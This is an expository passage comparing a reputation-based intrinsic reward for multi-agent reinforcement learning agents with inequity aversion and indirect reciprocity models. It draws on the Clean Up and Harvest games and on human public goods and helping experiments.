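Inequity aversion, one of those alternatives, has almost the same formula as the reputation reward. It is a dislike of earning more or less than other people, and economists have had a standard model of it since the 1990s. In many public goods games, it is hard to tell whether people are comparing earnings or contributions, so behaviour that looks like concern for reputation may also fit a dislike of unequal earnings.

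### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people share fairly in some experiments and act selfishly in others. They assumed that some people care only about money, while others also dislike unequal earnings. In a group of n players, a player who earns x_i gets the utility

U_i = x_i − envy/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − guilt/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

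Each sum covers the other n − 1 players. The envy weight sets the penalty for earning less than someone else, and the guilt weight sets the penalty for earning more.

Suppose three of the four players in the token game each give all 20 of their tokens and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider earns 44 and the others 24 each. With a guilt weight of 0.5, the free rider loses 0.5 × 20 = 10 and ends with a utility of 34. Giving all 20 tokens would have earned 32 with no penalty, so free riding is still the better choice. Giving becomes better when the guilt weight exceeds 0.6. In general, a player whose guilt weight is below 1 − M/n does best to contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

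Fehr and Schmidt required the envy weight to be at least as large as the guilt weight, because people in earlier experiments disliked earning less than someone else much more than they disliked earning more. They also required the guilt weight to be at least 0 and less than 1. At a weight of 1, a player who is ahead of one other person would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead, which they found very implausible. They set no upper limit on envy. A player with an envy weight of 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by 1.25 dollars, and they thought some people do behave this way. They also believed that some people enjoy being ahead, but left them out of the model because they had almost no effect on the predicted outcomes.

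### Guilt and envy as rewards in Clean Up

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues turned this utility function into a reward for learning agents. The original function compares final earnings, but in Clean Up one agent may eat an apple 50 steps after another does. The researchers therefore kept a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less, as in the contribution record of the later reputation model. On every step, an agent's reward was its own points minus envy and guilt penalties calculated from these totals. Every agent could observe everyone's total.

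Guilt worked in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of pollution and the group collected many apples. An agent that eats while others clean gets ahead of them and receives a penalty. Cleaning reduces the penalty because the other agents then have more apples to eat. The penalty also arrives soon after the selfish act, long before the apple shortage that the act causes. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

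Envy brought no improvement. An envious agent can narrow the gap by fining agents that are ahead, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. But in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, a single envious agent could protect the supply by fining the greedy ones, although the group lost much of its income to fines.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a final collective reward in Clean Up of 89 for ordinary selfish agents and 275 for inequity-averse ones. Inequity aversion is still a baseline for new methods, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026).

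Hughes and colleagues found their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, so envy counts more than guilt, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Even this small guilt weight matters, because the penalty applies on every step until the apple has faded from the running total. If the total faded by 3 percent a step, as the contribution record does, and the discount factor were 0.99 per step, an agent that stayed ahead of all the others would lose about 1.3 points in penalties for each apple, which is worth 1 point.

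An acknowledged weakness of these agents is that guilty ones are easy to exploit, so cooperation succeeded only when most of the group felt guilt.

### Giving less is earning more

Hughes and colleagues described the reputation reward in 2025 as analogous to inequity aversion. In the linear public goods game, the two are mathematically the same. Everyone has the same endowment and receives the same share of the pool, so only contributions make a difference when players compare earnings:

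own payoff − average payoff = average contribution − own contribution

In the example above, the average contribution is 15 tokens and the average payoff is 29. The free rider contributes 15 tokens less than average and earns 15 more. Each of the other three contributes 5 more than average and earns 5 less.

Substituting this into the reputation reward gives

r_i = −α × max(own payoff − average payoff, 0) − β × max(average payoff − own payoff, 0)

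This is inequity aversion with a guilt weight of α and an envy weight of β, except that the player compares itself with the average rather than with each of the other players. The weight on falling behind, which the researchers interpret as fear of a poor reputation, becomes guilt about earning too much, and the weight on getting ahead becomes envy.

With the middle values, 2.7 for guilt and 0.18 for envy, guilt is 15 times as strong as envy, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's ordering. The guilt weight is far above their limit of 1, although its size depends on the units. In Clean Up the weights multiply cleaning records, so only the ordering carries over from one game to the other.

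In a token game, contributions alone do not show whether a player dislikes giving less than the others or dislikes earning more than them. But if players dislike unequal earnings, the weights contradict the evidence on which Fehr and Schmidt based their ordering. Justifying the large α therefore requires a reason for people to care about contributions separately from money, and reputation is one candidate.

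Human players in Clean Up faced a similar trade-off. McKee and colleagues found that each step of above-average cleaning was associated with a loss of 0.97 apples (95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.06), close to the linear game's loss of exactly 1 token. The two numbers are close partly by luck, because a step and an apple are different units, but the direction matters. People who cleaned less than their group usually also earned more.

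McKee and colleagues report a slope but not the correlation, which would show how closely differences in cleaning and relative earnings go together. The slope's confidence interval allows an estimate, assuming an ordinary regression. Differences in cleaning would account for about 79 percent of the variation in relative earnings if each participant counted once, but only about 21 percent if each counted once per episode. In the second case, many people who cleaned as much as the others would still have earned noticeably more or less than them, so the two motives could be tested against each other with the existing data.

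### Comparing with each member instead of the average

The 2018 agents compared themselves with every other agent separately, as Fehr and Schmidt's players do, whereas the reputation reward compares each agent with the group's average. The difference matters mainly for players between the highest and lowest contributors. Suppose three players give 0, 10 and 20 tokens. The middle player is at the average, so its reputation reward is zero. Under pairwise comparison with the same weights, that player would lose (2.7 × 10 + 0.18 × 10)/2 = 14.4 points for being 10 tokens behind one member and 10 ahead of the other.

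The choice of comparison also determines whether cooperation survives free riders. If players match the group average, one member who always gives nothing eventually brings everyone's contributions down to zero. Contributors can keep each other contributing if players compare themselves with each peer separately.

Consider a contributor in a group where a share f of the other members give nothing and the rest all give the same amount. By giving one token less, the contributor

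- gains 1 − M/n in payoff;
- saves β × f, because the lead over the free riders shrinks;
- loses α × (1 − f), because the contributor is now behind the other contributors.

Contributing remains the best choice as long as the loss is larger than the two gains together, which means

f < (M/n + α − 1)/(α + β)

Fehr and Schmidt proved the same condition for their model, with guilt in place of α and envy in place of β. In the token game, M/n is 0.4, so the limit is 2.1/2.88, or about 0.73. In a group of four, two players could keep giving 20 tokens each while the other two gave nothing.

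The table shows how the limit depends on the weights.

| Guilt weight (α) | Envy weight (β) | Largest tolerable share of free riders | Free riders tolerated in a group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 2.7 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 2 |

Only the first two rows satisfy both of Fehr and Schmidt's conditions. Under those conditions the limit is always below half of M/n, here 0.2, so one free rider in a group of four ends cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt used this to explain why, on average, 73 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round of the experiments they reviewed. The third row has the same 15-to-1 ratio as the reputation reward but a guilt weight below 1, and one free rider still ends cooperation. Tolerance of free riders therefore depends on the size of α as well as on the reversed ordering.

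Using the average therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain in the model. With the weights at their published values, comparing each pair of agents instead would make contributors in the token game much harder to discourage. The difference should be smaller in Clean Up, because even selfish players have some reason to clean.

### Where the two models part

The equivalence requires that all players have the same endowment and can change their position only by giving. When players start with different amounts, the difference between their payoffs is the difference in what they kept. Inequity aversion then pushes them to keep equal amounts, while the reputation reward pushes them to give equal amounts.

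Suppose two players have 30 tokens each and two have 10 each, and everyone gives 10. The reputation reward is zero for all four. But the richer players have 20 tokens left and the poorer ones have none, so if they were inequity-averse, the richer players would feel guilt and the poorer ones envy. To equalise earnings, each richer player would have to give 20 tokens more than each poorer one.

The table lists this and other cases in which the predictions differ.

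| Situation | Reputation reward | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Richer and poorer members give the same amount | No penalty | Guilt for the richer, envy for the poorer |
| A fast apple picker cleans as much as everyone else | No penalty | Guilt |
| A member receives a windfall | No change | More guilt, so more giving |
| Contributions are visible but earnings are hidden | Works normally | Works only if players can infer earnings |
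| Earnings are visible but contributions are hidden | Works only if players can infer contributions | Works normally |
| A free rider receives a large fine | Penalty remains | Guilt shrinks or disappears |
| A member neither cleans nor eats | Penalty for a low record | No guilt |

The last two rows apply directly to Clean Up. A free rider who is 30 points ahead of the other players and receives a 40-point ticket falls 10 points behind them. An inequity-averse player in that position no longer incurs a guilt penalty and has less reason to clean, while a player with the reputation reward is as far behind in cleaning as before. The human data could show what ticketed free riders did next.

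Inequity aversion also gives players a reason to issue tickets. Suppose four members of a group of five have cleaned and earned the same, while the fifth has free-ridden and is far ahead. A cleaner who tickets the free rider loses 4 points and narrows the gap between them by 36, but falls 4 points behind each of the other three cleaners. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the ticket is worthwhile if the cleaner's envy weight is above two-thirds, as it would be for many of the people they describe. The reputation reward offers no immediate benefit from issuing a ticket, because a ticket changes nobody's cleaning record.

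Hughes and colleagues (2018) used three small games to show that guilt can change agents' behavior even without a public good. In one game, two agents sat in separate rooms, and the agent with more apples could press a button to add apples to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents, who never did. In another game, guilty agents pressed the button even when they could only lose apples. The reputation reward would produce such gifts only if the researchers counted pressing the button as a contribution.

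### Evidence from unequal and hidden rewards

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents are unequal from the start. They used a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The low earners were behind even when everyone behaved equally well, so they received a heavy penalty that restraint could not remove.

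The researchers illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner gets five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. If we compare their sentences, the betrayed partner seems to be the one who should feel guilty, because the partner's sentence is shorter.

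Demir and colleagues corrected this by scaling each agent's earnings between its own lowest and highest running totals before comparing agents. Both types of agent then cooperated. The reputation reward avoids the problem more directly, by comparing conduct instead of earnings. But it would also hold unequal agents to the same standard of cleaning. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence on their surroundings should meet a higher standard, and they gave such agents larger penalty weights.

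They did not test the reputation reward, and their experiments used only simulated agents. Their review of earlier work on unequal Prisoner's Dilemmas suggests that inequality usually lowers cooperation, but findings differ on which players cause the drop. Several studies found more defection among disadvantaged players, as we would expect from envy. Another found that players with high rewards were especially unlikely to cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with strong guilt.

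Hiding players' earnings from one another is a less clean test of inequity aversion than it first seems. As Fehr and Schmidt had already pointed out, players who know the rules can work out one another's payoffs, so inequity aversion can affect their decisions even if the experimenter never displays the results.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained each agent to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. The agent then applied the same predictor to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It never received the others' actual rewards.

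In Clean Up, these agents collected more apples than inequity-averse agents that had access to the true rewards, and the poorest agent earned more than twice as much. Each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, whereas in 2018 two agents did the regular cleaning. We would also expect equal cleaning from agents that wanted to match one another's contributions, so it is weak evidence of a concern for reputation.

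The improvement depended on the agents estimating what each agent was likely to earn next, as well as what it had already earned. Without this second estimate, agents judge a cleaner to be far behind a peer that is eating, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to collect too. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true rewards and a strong guilt weight, the agents stopped eating and harvested nothing, which avoided guilt but helped nobody (the last row of the table). Agents with the reputation reward cannot avoid their penalty by not eating, since only cleaning improves their records.

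These results also affect how to interpret the human experiment. In both conditions, participants in Clean Up saw their own earnings but were never shown anyone else's. The identifiable condition is therefore close to the case of visible contributions and hidden earnings, except that players could watch others eat apples and could guess that someone with a short cleaning bar had been in the orchard. To separate the motives, an experimenter would have to prevent such guesses, for example by secretly making apples worth different amounts to different players. The experimenter could instead replace the cleaning bars with bars that show apples collected. If people are bothered by unequal earnings, the new bars should raise cleaning at least as much as the old ones.

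### Whether other social rewards predict the anonymity effect

The alternatives that Hughes and colleagues expect to miss the anonymity effect include four main types of social reward:

- **Inequity aversion** penalises differences in earnings.
- **Social value orientation** gives each agent a preferred ratio between its own earnings and the average of the others. Agents lose reward as they move away from it.
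- **Reciprocity** rewards an agent for imitating how "nice" the others are, so it cleans more when they do.
- **Social influence** rewards an agent when its actions have a large effect on what the others do next.

According to Hughes and colleagues, anonymity should not affect the first two because they depend on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. Reciprocity depends only on how much the others clean, and influence does not explicitly require agents to track identities.

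The same reasoning applies to the reputation reward. It uses an agent's own record and the group's average, so swapping any two other agents' records doesn't change it. An agent could calculate the average without telling the others apart, by counting how many of them clean on each step and reducing the running total by 3 percent each time. In the anonymous condition, the reputation agents cleaned less because the researchers had degraded their information about contributions, not because they couldn't tell the others apart.

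A fair comparison would also degrade the inequity-averse agents' information. The result might depend on how the program treats agents that are out of sight. Suppose two agents are cleaning and have running reward totals of zero, while three are eating and have totals of 6. With full information, each eater is 6 points ahead of two of the other four agents, so its guilt penalty is the guilt weight times an average lead of 3. If the cleaners are out of sight and the program counts their missing rewards as zero, the penalty is the same, because their totals are zero anyway. If the program leaves them out, each eater is compared only with the other eaters and its guilt penalty is zero. Inequity-averse agents would probably keep cleaning if missing rewards count as zero, and clean less if missing agents are left out.

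Pairwise inequity aversion may depend on telling agents apart even more than the reputation reward does. To compute how far ahead it is of each peer, an agent must remember what that peer has eaten. Demir and colleagues developed a version for agents with a limited view, where each agent keeps a separate estimate for every other agent and updates it when they meet. It performed about as well as the version with full information. But if all the agents looked alike, an agent could not tell which estimate to update.

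When Mohamed and colleagues limited their agents' view of Clean Up to a 15-by-15-square window, cooperation collapsed among the inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards. The estimates of current rewards remained accurate, but the predictions of future rewards became misleading, and removing those predictions partly restored cooperation. This shows that losing information can disrupt inequity aversion. The restricted view does not simulate anonymity, because the agents still knew which observations belonged to whom.

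Reciprocity is perhaps the rival most likely to predict the human result. It is a form of conditional cooperation, and the anonymous display could have weakened it by hiding the others' cleaning bars. Hughes and colleagues are right that a reciprocating player does not need to know who is cleaning, but the player still needs to see how much cleaning is being done.

It is unclear how anonymity would affect the influence reward. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* reports collective rewards of 190, 166 and 392 in Clean Up for three versions of it. In the version that scored 392, each agent learned a model of how the others behave. Agents that look identical should be harder to model individually, so anonymity might weaken this version, but that is a guess.

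Hughes and colleagues write that they "believe" their claim, and they report no tests of the rival agents under anonymity. No published study appears to have trained any of the four types in both the identifiable and the anonymous conditions. Researchers could test the claim fairly simply by training each type once with full information about the others and once with information degraded by the same rule, then comparing the fall in cleaning with the 15 percent fall among people.

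One success in such a test would not be enough to identify a motive, because many different rewards can improve results in Clean Up. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) compared social value orientation and social influence with a curiosity reward that has no social content. All three improved only marginally on ordinary agents, and curiosity did about as well as influence. A reward can therefore help agents discover cleaning without resembling any reason people have for cleaning.

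## Reputation as a means to later payoffs

People might also clean the river because they expect those who see them do it to treat them better later, enough to make the sacrifice worthwhile. This motive doesn't require them to care whether their reputation is lower than anyone else's. It explains the drop in cleaning under anonymity as easily as the reputation reward does. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need experiments in which contributions stay visible but no longer lead to better treatment.

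### Indirect reciprocity and image scores

A good reputation can raise later payoffs through indirect reciprocity, in which people reward those who have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) built the standard model in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Their simulation repeatedly picks a donor and a recipient at random. The donor can give up c of its own payoff to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's image score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. A donor helps only if the recipient's score reaches the threshold set by the donor's strategy. Individuals then leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, so strategies that earn higher payoffs spread.

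In one simulation, 100 individuals had an average of 2.5 interactions per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. After 166 generations, everyone followed the rule of helping anyone with a score of zero or more. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutations, the population cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Unconditional helpers gradually replaced discriminating ones, and defectors then exploited the unconditional helpers.

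Nowak and Sigmund also showed that cooperation requires

q > c/b

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. The reason is simple if everyone else discriminates and people are donors and recipients equally often. Someone who never helps saves c in each turn as donor. In each turn as recipient, they lose b if the donor knows their record, so the average loss is q × b. Anonymity reduces cooperation in this model by lowering q.

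The information also has to be accurate. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, simulated agents that told one another about their previous partners. When agents met at random and cooperated conditionally, truthful gossip produced about as much cooperation as direct experience alone. Cooperation fell sharply when agents tried to damage their last partner's standing by always reporting that the partner had defected.

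Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested the model in an experiment with 79 people and found that donors favoured recipients with higher scores. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) replicated this result with six groups of ten. Recipients who got a donation had scores that averaged 0.92 above the group's mean in that round, while those who were refused averaged 0.46 below it. Yet players with higher final scores did not end up with more money. Chance gave some players more turns as donor and fewer as recipient, which may have hidden a benefit.

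Both experiments leave the donors' motives unclear, because a donor who helps a generous recipient may want to reward that person but also improves the donor's own score.

### Helping with and without a public score

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) separated these motives in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* by showing only half of the players' scores at any time. Eighty students in Zurich played in five groups of 16 for 80 periods. In each period, a donor could spend 6 points to give a randomly assigned recipient 15. A player's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Each player had a public score for half of the experiment and a private one for the other half, and everyone knew this from the start. Donors with private scores could still see a recipient's score if it was public, but helping could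 not improve their own reputation.

The table shows how often donors helped.

| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's score private | 37% | 32% |

Donors with public scores helped roughly twice as often as donors with private scores, who helped about a third of the time. Donors with private scores also helped more often when the recipient had a higher score, so some people reward generosity even when they can gain nothing by it.

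The scores that players maintained are better evidence that donors were investing in their reputations than the doubling is, since the doubling could also occur if donors simply enjoyed looking generous. Given how others behaved, the most profitable public score was 4 out of 5. Players with that score earned an average of 2.42 points per period, compared with 1.92 for a score of 5 and nothing for a score of 0. The most common public score was also 4. Donors helped more when their public score fell below 4 and less when it rose above 4, but did not do this when their score was private. People who wanted to look as generous as possible would have aimed for 5.

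This behaviour looks much like the matching that the reputation reward produces. Donors with public scores helped a little over 70 percent of the time, which corresponds to an average score of about 3.6. A player who aimed for the most profitable score would therefore have stayed close to the group average without caring about it. People in a public goods game could likewise match each other because they have learned how much generosity is enough to secure good treatment.

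Of the 80 players, 43 helped at least twice as often when their score was public as when it was private, and 20 of these never helped when it was private. About a fifth of all players did not respond to the incentive. Strongly strategic players who ignored recipients' scores earned 1.23 times their session's average, while players who rewarded generous recipients but were not strongly strategic earned 0.69 times the average. If payoffs determined which types survived, the strategic players would displace the rewarders whose help they depend on. The investment account therefore explains why people build reputations better than it explains why others reward them.

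### Two names for the same player

A public score changed both who could see a player's behaviour and what the player could later earn from it. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, came closer to changing only the later earnings. They put 120 students in groups of six and gave each student two pseudonyms. The students played a mix of public goods rounds and helping rounds. In a public goods round, each player could put €1.25 into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In a helping round, a donor could pay €1.25 so that another player received €2.

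Players used their "transferable" name in all the helping rounds and some of the public goods rounds. Donors in the helping rounds could see everything a recipient had done under that name. In the other public goods rounds, players used a second name and knew donors would never see what they did under it.

Half the groups played ten public goods rounds under the transferable name and then five under the other name. Players contributed in 63.0 percent of cases under the transferable name and 43.7 percent under the other (p = 0.047). The remaining groups used the names in the opposite order and contributed in 66.0 and 48.2 percent of cases (p = 0.009).

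A contribution of €1.25 returned about 42 cents to the contributor, so its net cost was 83 cents. It paid for itself if it raised the expected number of later €2 gifts by at least 0.42. A contribution made under the second name could not earn any gifts.

The reputation reward would not predict this difference. Players saw what each member of the group had contributed under either name, so an aversion to contributing less than one's peers would have been equally strong under both. Donors would see the transferable name's record again in later rounds, and a wish to look good to this larger audience may explain part of the gap, but later payoffs are the simpler explanation.

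Other motives could explain the contributions of 44 to 48 percent under the second name. Players may have disliked falling behind, wanted to help the group, or hoped their own contributions would encourage others to contribute.

### When a reputation stops paying

The table compares the two accounts in a token game with separate rounds. It assumes that players with the reputation reward are already matching one another.

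| Change in the game | Investment | Reputation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Future partners will not learn about contributions | Contributions fall | No change |
| Players know that this is the last round | Contributions fall | No change |
| A player's own record is hidden but the others' are visible | That player contributes less | No change |
| Giving more than average would earn better treatment | Contributions rise | No change |

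Taken literally, the investment account even predicts that nobody will ever help in a game with a known end. Selfish players have no reason to help in the last round. If everyone knows this, a good reputation has no value in the round before, and so on back to the start. Engelmann and Fischbacher note that people rarely reason through so many steps. A more realistic prediction is that cooperation lasts until the end is near and then drops.

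A drop in contributions at the end is not enough to identify the motive, because contributions also fell over the rounds in Fehr and Gächter's experiment without punishment, where players could not build reputations. A good test needs a comparison group that is equally experienced but does not know the end is coming.

In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) tested 114 students in 19 groups of six. All groups played 16 rounds that included both public goods and helping games, followed by four more public goods rounds. Before these last four rounds, ten groups learned that there would be no more helping rounds. Their contributions declined, while the nine groups that still expected helping rounds kept contributing. Everyone could still see each player's contributions, so the announcement removed the future payoff from a good reputation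 without hiding anyone's record.

The decline rules out the reputation reward as everyone's main motive, but some people may still have had it. By the formula for the token game, matching the group is in a player's interest if α is above 0.8, given six players and a multiplier of 2. If everyone had an α above that level, the announcement would have made no difference. But one member who stops contributing can gradually lower everyone else's contributions if the others match the group. If a quarter of people help only when it benefits them, as in Engelmann and Fischbacher's sample, 82 percent of randomly formed groups of six would include at least one of them.

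In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, helping fell only in the last two periods, mainly among donors with public scores. Nearly all of the decline in this group came from players who had been strongly strategic throughout. This fits well with the idea that helping is an investment in reputation, because the players who responded most to having a public score were also those who stopped helping when it lost its value.

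The Clean Up experiment offers no comparable test. Participants did not know exactly when an episode would end, and cleaning in the final seconds would have been pointless anyway because new apples need time to grow. Group scores did not change significantly across episodes, but this does not show whether participants were investing in reputation for later payoffs, because someone doing so would clean less in the last episode only if they knew it was the last.

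### Learning agents that can see reputations

If investment in reputation can explain human cooperation, agents that care only about their game rewards should be able to learn to invest in it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their ten agents used Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table estimating the value of each action in each situation. Random pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and its partner gained more than 1. Each agent had a reputation label of "good" or "bad", which served only as information.

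A central program assigned the labels using a norm called Stern Judging. Agents earned a good label by cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a bad label otherwise. Evolutionary models predict about 70 percent cooperation under this norm when the benefit is five times the cost. The Q-learners did little better than under a norm that gave everyone a bad label. Even with a benefit ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

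Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under Stern Judging, because a good label brings no benefit if nobody responds to it. Early in training, agents behave almost at random, so an agent's label has little effect on how others treat it, whereas defecting raises its payoff immediately. Once most agents defect, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff and gets nothing back. The labels also have no built-in meaning, so some agents may learn to help "good" partners while others learn to help "bad" ones.

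Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to include fixed agents that always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. When these made up 20 percent of the population, the others reliably learned to do the same. The other was an intrinsic reward that they call introspection, based on what an agent would earn by playing against a copy of itself. The agent's total reward can be written as

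R = (1 − w) × actual payoff + w × payoff against itself

The paper uses the symbol α for the weight, but its formula and its text disagree about which of the two terms α multiplies, so w is clearer here. Consider an agent choosing between always cooperating and always defecting. Cooperating costs c in the actual game and gains b − c in the imagined one, so it pays when

w > c/b

This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition with w in place of q. A high q makes cooperation profitable because others respond to reputation, whereas a high w makes it rewarding whatever others do, because the agent cares about a payoff it never receives. With a benefit five times the cost, the threshold is 0.2. The researchers' preferred setting of α = 0.6 meets the condition whichever term α multiplies.

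Introspection raised cooperation to at most 75 percent, because it did not help agents agree on what the labels meant. Making 5 percent of the population fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90 percent. When agents also had to learn how to assign the labels, the researchers needed both introspection and a population of half fixed agents to reach 80 percent.

Later work gives more support to the idea that agents can learn to invest in their reputation without an intrinsic reward. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, found high cooperation among 50 Q-learners under Stern Judging when the benefit of help was ten times its cost. When an agent receives help, it credits the benefit to its own last action in a similar encounter, which makes the return on a good reputation easier to learn.

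Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports cooperation among 500 Q-learners that could see their own reputation and their partner's. Once enough agents discriminated between good and bad partners, the rest quickly followed. Whether a population reached this tipping point depended on both the norm and the details of the learning algorithm. Agents learned to cooperate under Stern Judging and under a norm that condemned only defection against good partners. Image scoring led to mutual defection, although it had supported cooperation in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation. In both Chiva Gil's model and that of Smit and Santos, reputation is purely information, and agents build a good one only because it improves their payoffs.

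### Information compared with reward

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares the two uses of reputation directly. In this work by Ren and colleagues, 400 agents on a grid play social dilemmas with their four neighbours, and each agent learns both how to play and how to rate its neighbours. An agent's reputation P is a running average of these ratings, between 0 and 1. Its reward is

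r = game payoff × [β + (1 − β) × P]

so a poor reputation shrinks whatever the agent earns. (This β is unrelated to the getting-ahead weight.) The table shows the share of agents that cooperated after training in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0.

| How agents use reputation | Defector gets 1.1, exploited cooperator −0.1 | Defector gets 1.3, exploited cooperator −0.3 |
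|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| As information only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| As information and in the reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Information was nearly sufficient when the temptation to defect was small, but useless when the temptation was larger. Adding reputation to the reward changed the incentives. In the harder game, if cooperators have a reputation of 1 and long-term defectors have 0, a defector surrounded by cooperators receives 1.3 × β per neighbour instead of 1.3. This is less than a cooperator's 1 if β is below about 0.77.

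This reward is harder to classify than the DeepMind penalty, which is purely internal. Other agents decide its size, as they would with an outside payment, but they do not give the agent anything. Like an internal reward, it only changes the reward that the agent learns from.

Reputation can also change the learning process itself. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), it adjusts how much agents explore.

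### Rewards that only speed up learning

Ren and colleagues call their method reward shaping, a term used both for rewards that help an agent find the policy that was already best and for rewards that change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping is the standard way to do the first. The designer gives every state of the game a number Φ, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. On each step, the agent receives an extra reward of

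F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted total is simply −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did in between. The extra rewards can guide an agent early in training, but they cannot make a bad policy better than a good one.

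The reputation reward does not cancel in this way. An agent that stays behind its group keeps losing points and never gets them back, while one that keeps up loses little. In the token game, an α above 0.8 changes a player's best contribution from zero to whatever the others give. The DeepMind penalty changes what agents learn to do, though it may also speed up learning.

Researchers could turn the penalty into pure shaping by using it as the potential. In the earlier worked example, agent D had a reputation reward of −10.80, which would become −8.32 after one step of cleaning or −10.48 after one step of staying idle. With γ = 0.99, D would receive an extra reward of 2.56 for cleaning and 0.43 for staying idle, so the immediate advantage of cleaning is almost the same as under the original penalty. As D's record faded, however, later shaping rewards would gradually cancel this advantage.

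Training agents with this version would test whether the reputation reward only nudges learning, as Hughes and colleagues claimed in their 2025 reinterpretation of the model. If these agents cleaned less than the original ones, the original agents must have cleaned partly to avoid the penalty itself.

The same distinction applies to people. Discomfort at having a poor reputation could act as an early warning of worse treatment later, helping people learn which actions benefit them, without changing their goals. People could also want to avoid the discomfort for its own sake, and would then give up money to do so even if no worse treatment followed.

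### Short games and lasting habits

Players in Clean Up seem to have had little reason to invest in a reputation for later payoffs, because the session was short and no future partner could reward a good cleaner. Van Vugt and Hardy also found that people gave more in public even when their gift could not affect the outcome, which suggests that being seen matters in itself.

But a good record could help a player during the session, because each group stayed together and players could ticket anyone they saw neglecting the river. The earlier rough estimate suggests that an extra step of cleaning lost the cleaner only about 0.04 apples overall, so the 12 extra steps that the average identifiable participant cleaned would have lost them about half a point. A ticket took 40 points from its target, so the extra cleaning would have made up for this loss if it prevented about one ticket in every 87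 player-episodes. The estimate is correlational and the true loss may be higher, but a small fear of tickets could be enough to motivate the extra cleaning.

A payoff theorist can also explain generosity that earns nothing in the laboratory. Outside it, people usually meet again and gossip about each other, so they may bring habits into the laboratory that normally benefit them. Engelmann and Fischbacher mention that donors with private scores may have had psychological mechanisms suited to situations where reputation matters, or may have internalised reputation building during the game. Arai and colleagues' finding that people's behaviour followed their beliefs about everyday life also fits this explanation.

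If so, the habits are fairly flexible. Semmann and colleagues' participants contributed less as soon as they switched to a name that donors would never see. But Engelmann and Fischbacher's donors with private scores did not gradually stop helping, which we might expect them to do if they were unlearning a habit that no longer benefited them. Forty periods may have been too few to undo years of experience, and some of these donors probably helped out of kindness.

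A habit of cooperating whenever others are watching, even when it brings no benefit, is hard to distinguish from an internal motive. The main difference is that a habit should weaken with experience if it repeatedly brings no benefit, while an internal reward would keep supporting the behaviour. Researchers could test this in Clean Up by removing the tickets, forming new groups of strangers for every episode and running many more episodes. Habit would be the better explanation if visible records lost their effect over time, and an internal motive would be if they did not.

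## Is falling behind worse than getting ahead is good?

In the DeepMind model, the penalty for contributing less than the group's average is about 15 times the penalty for contributing more than it by the same amount. This resembles loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, except that loss-averse people still enjoy gains, while the model slightly penalizes getting ahead. Evidence that people have a similar internal motive therefore has to show both how much worse they find falling behind and whether they find getting ahead pleasant or unpleasant.

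People can judge their reputation against their peers' reputations, as in the formula, or against their own earlier reputation. They may also care about public labels, and may dread being known as the stingiest member of a group more than they would enjoy being known as the most generous.

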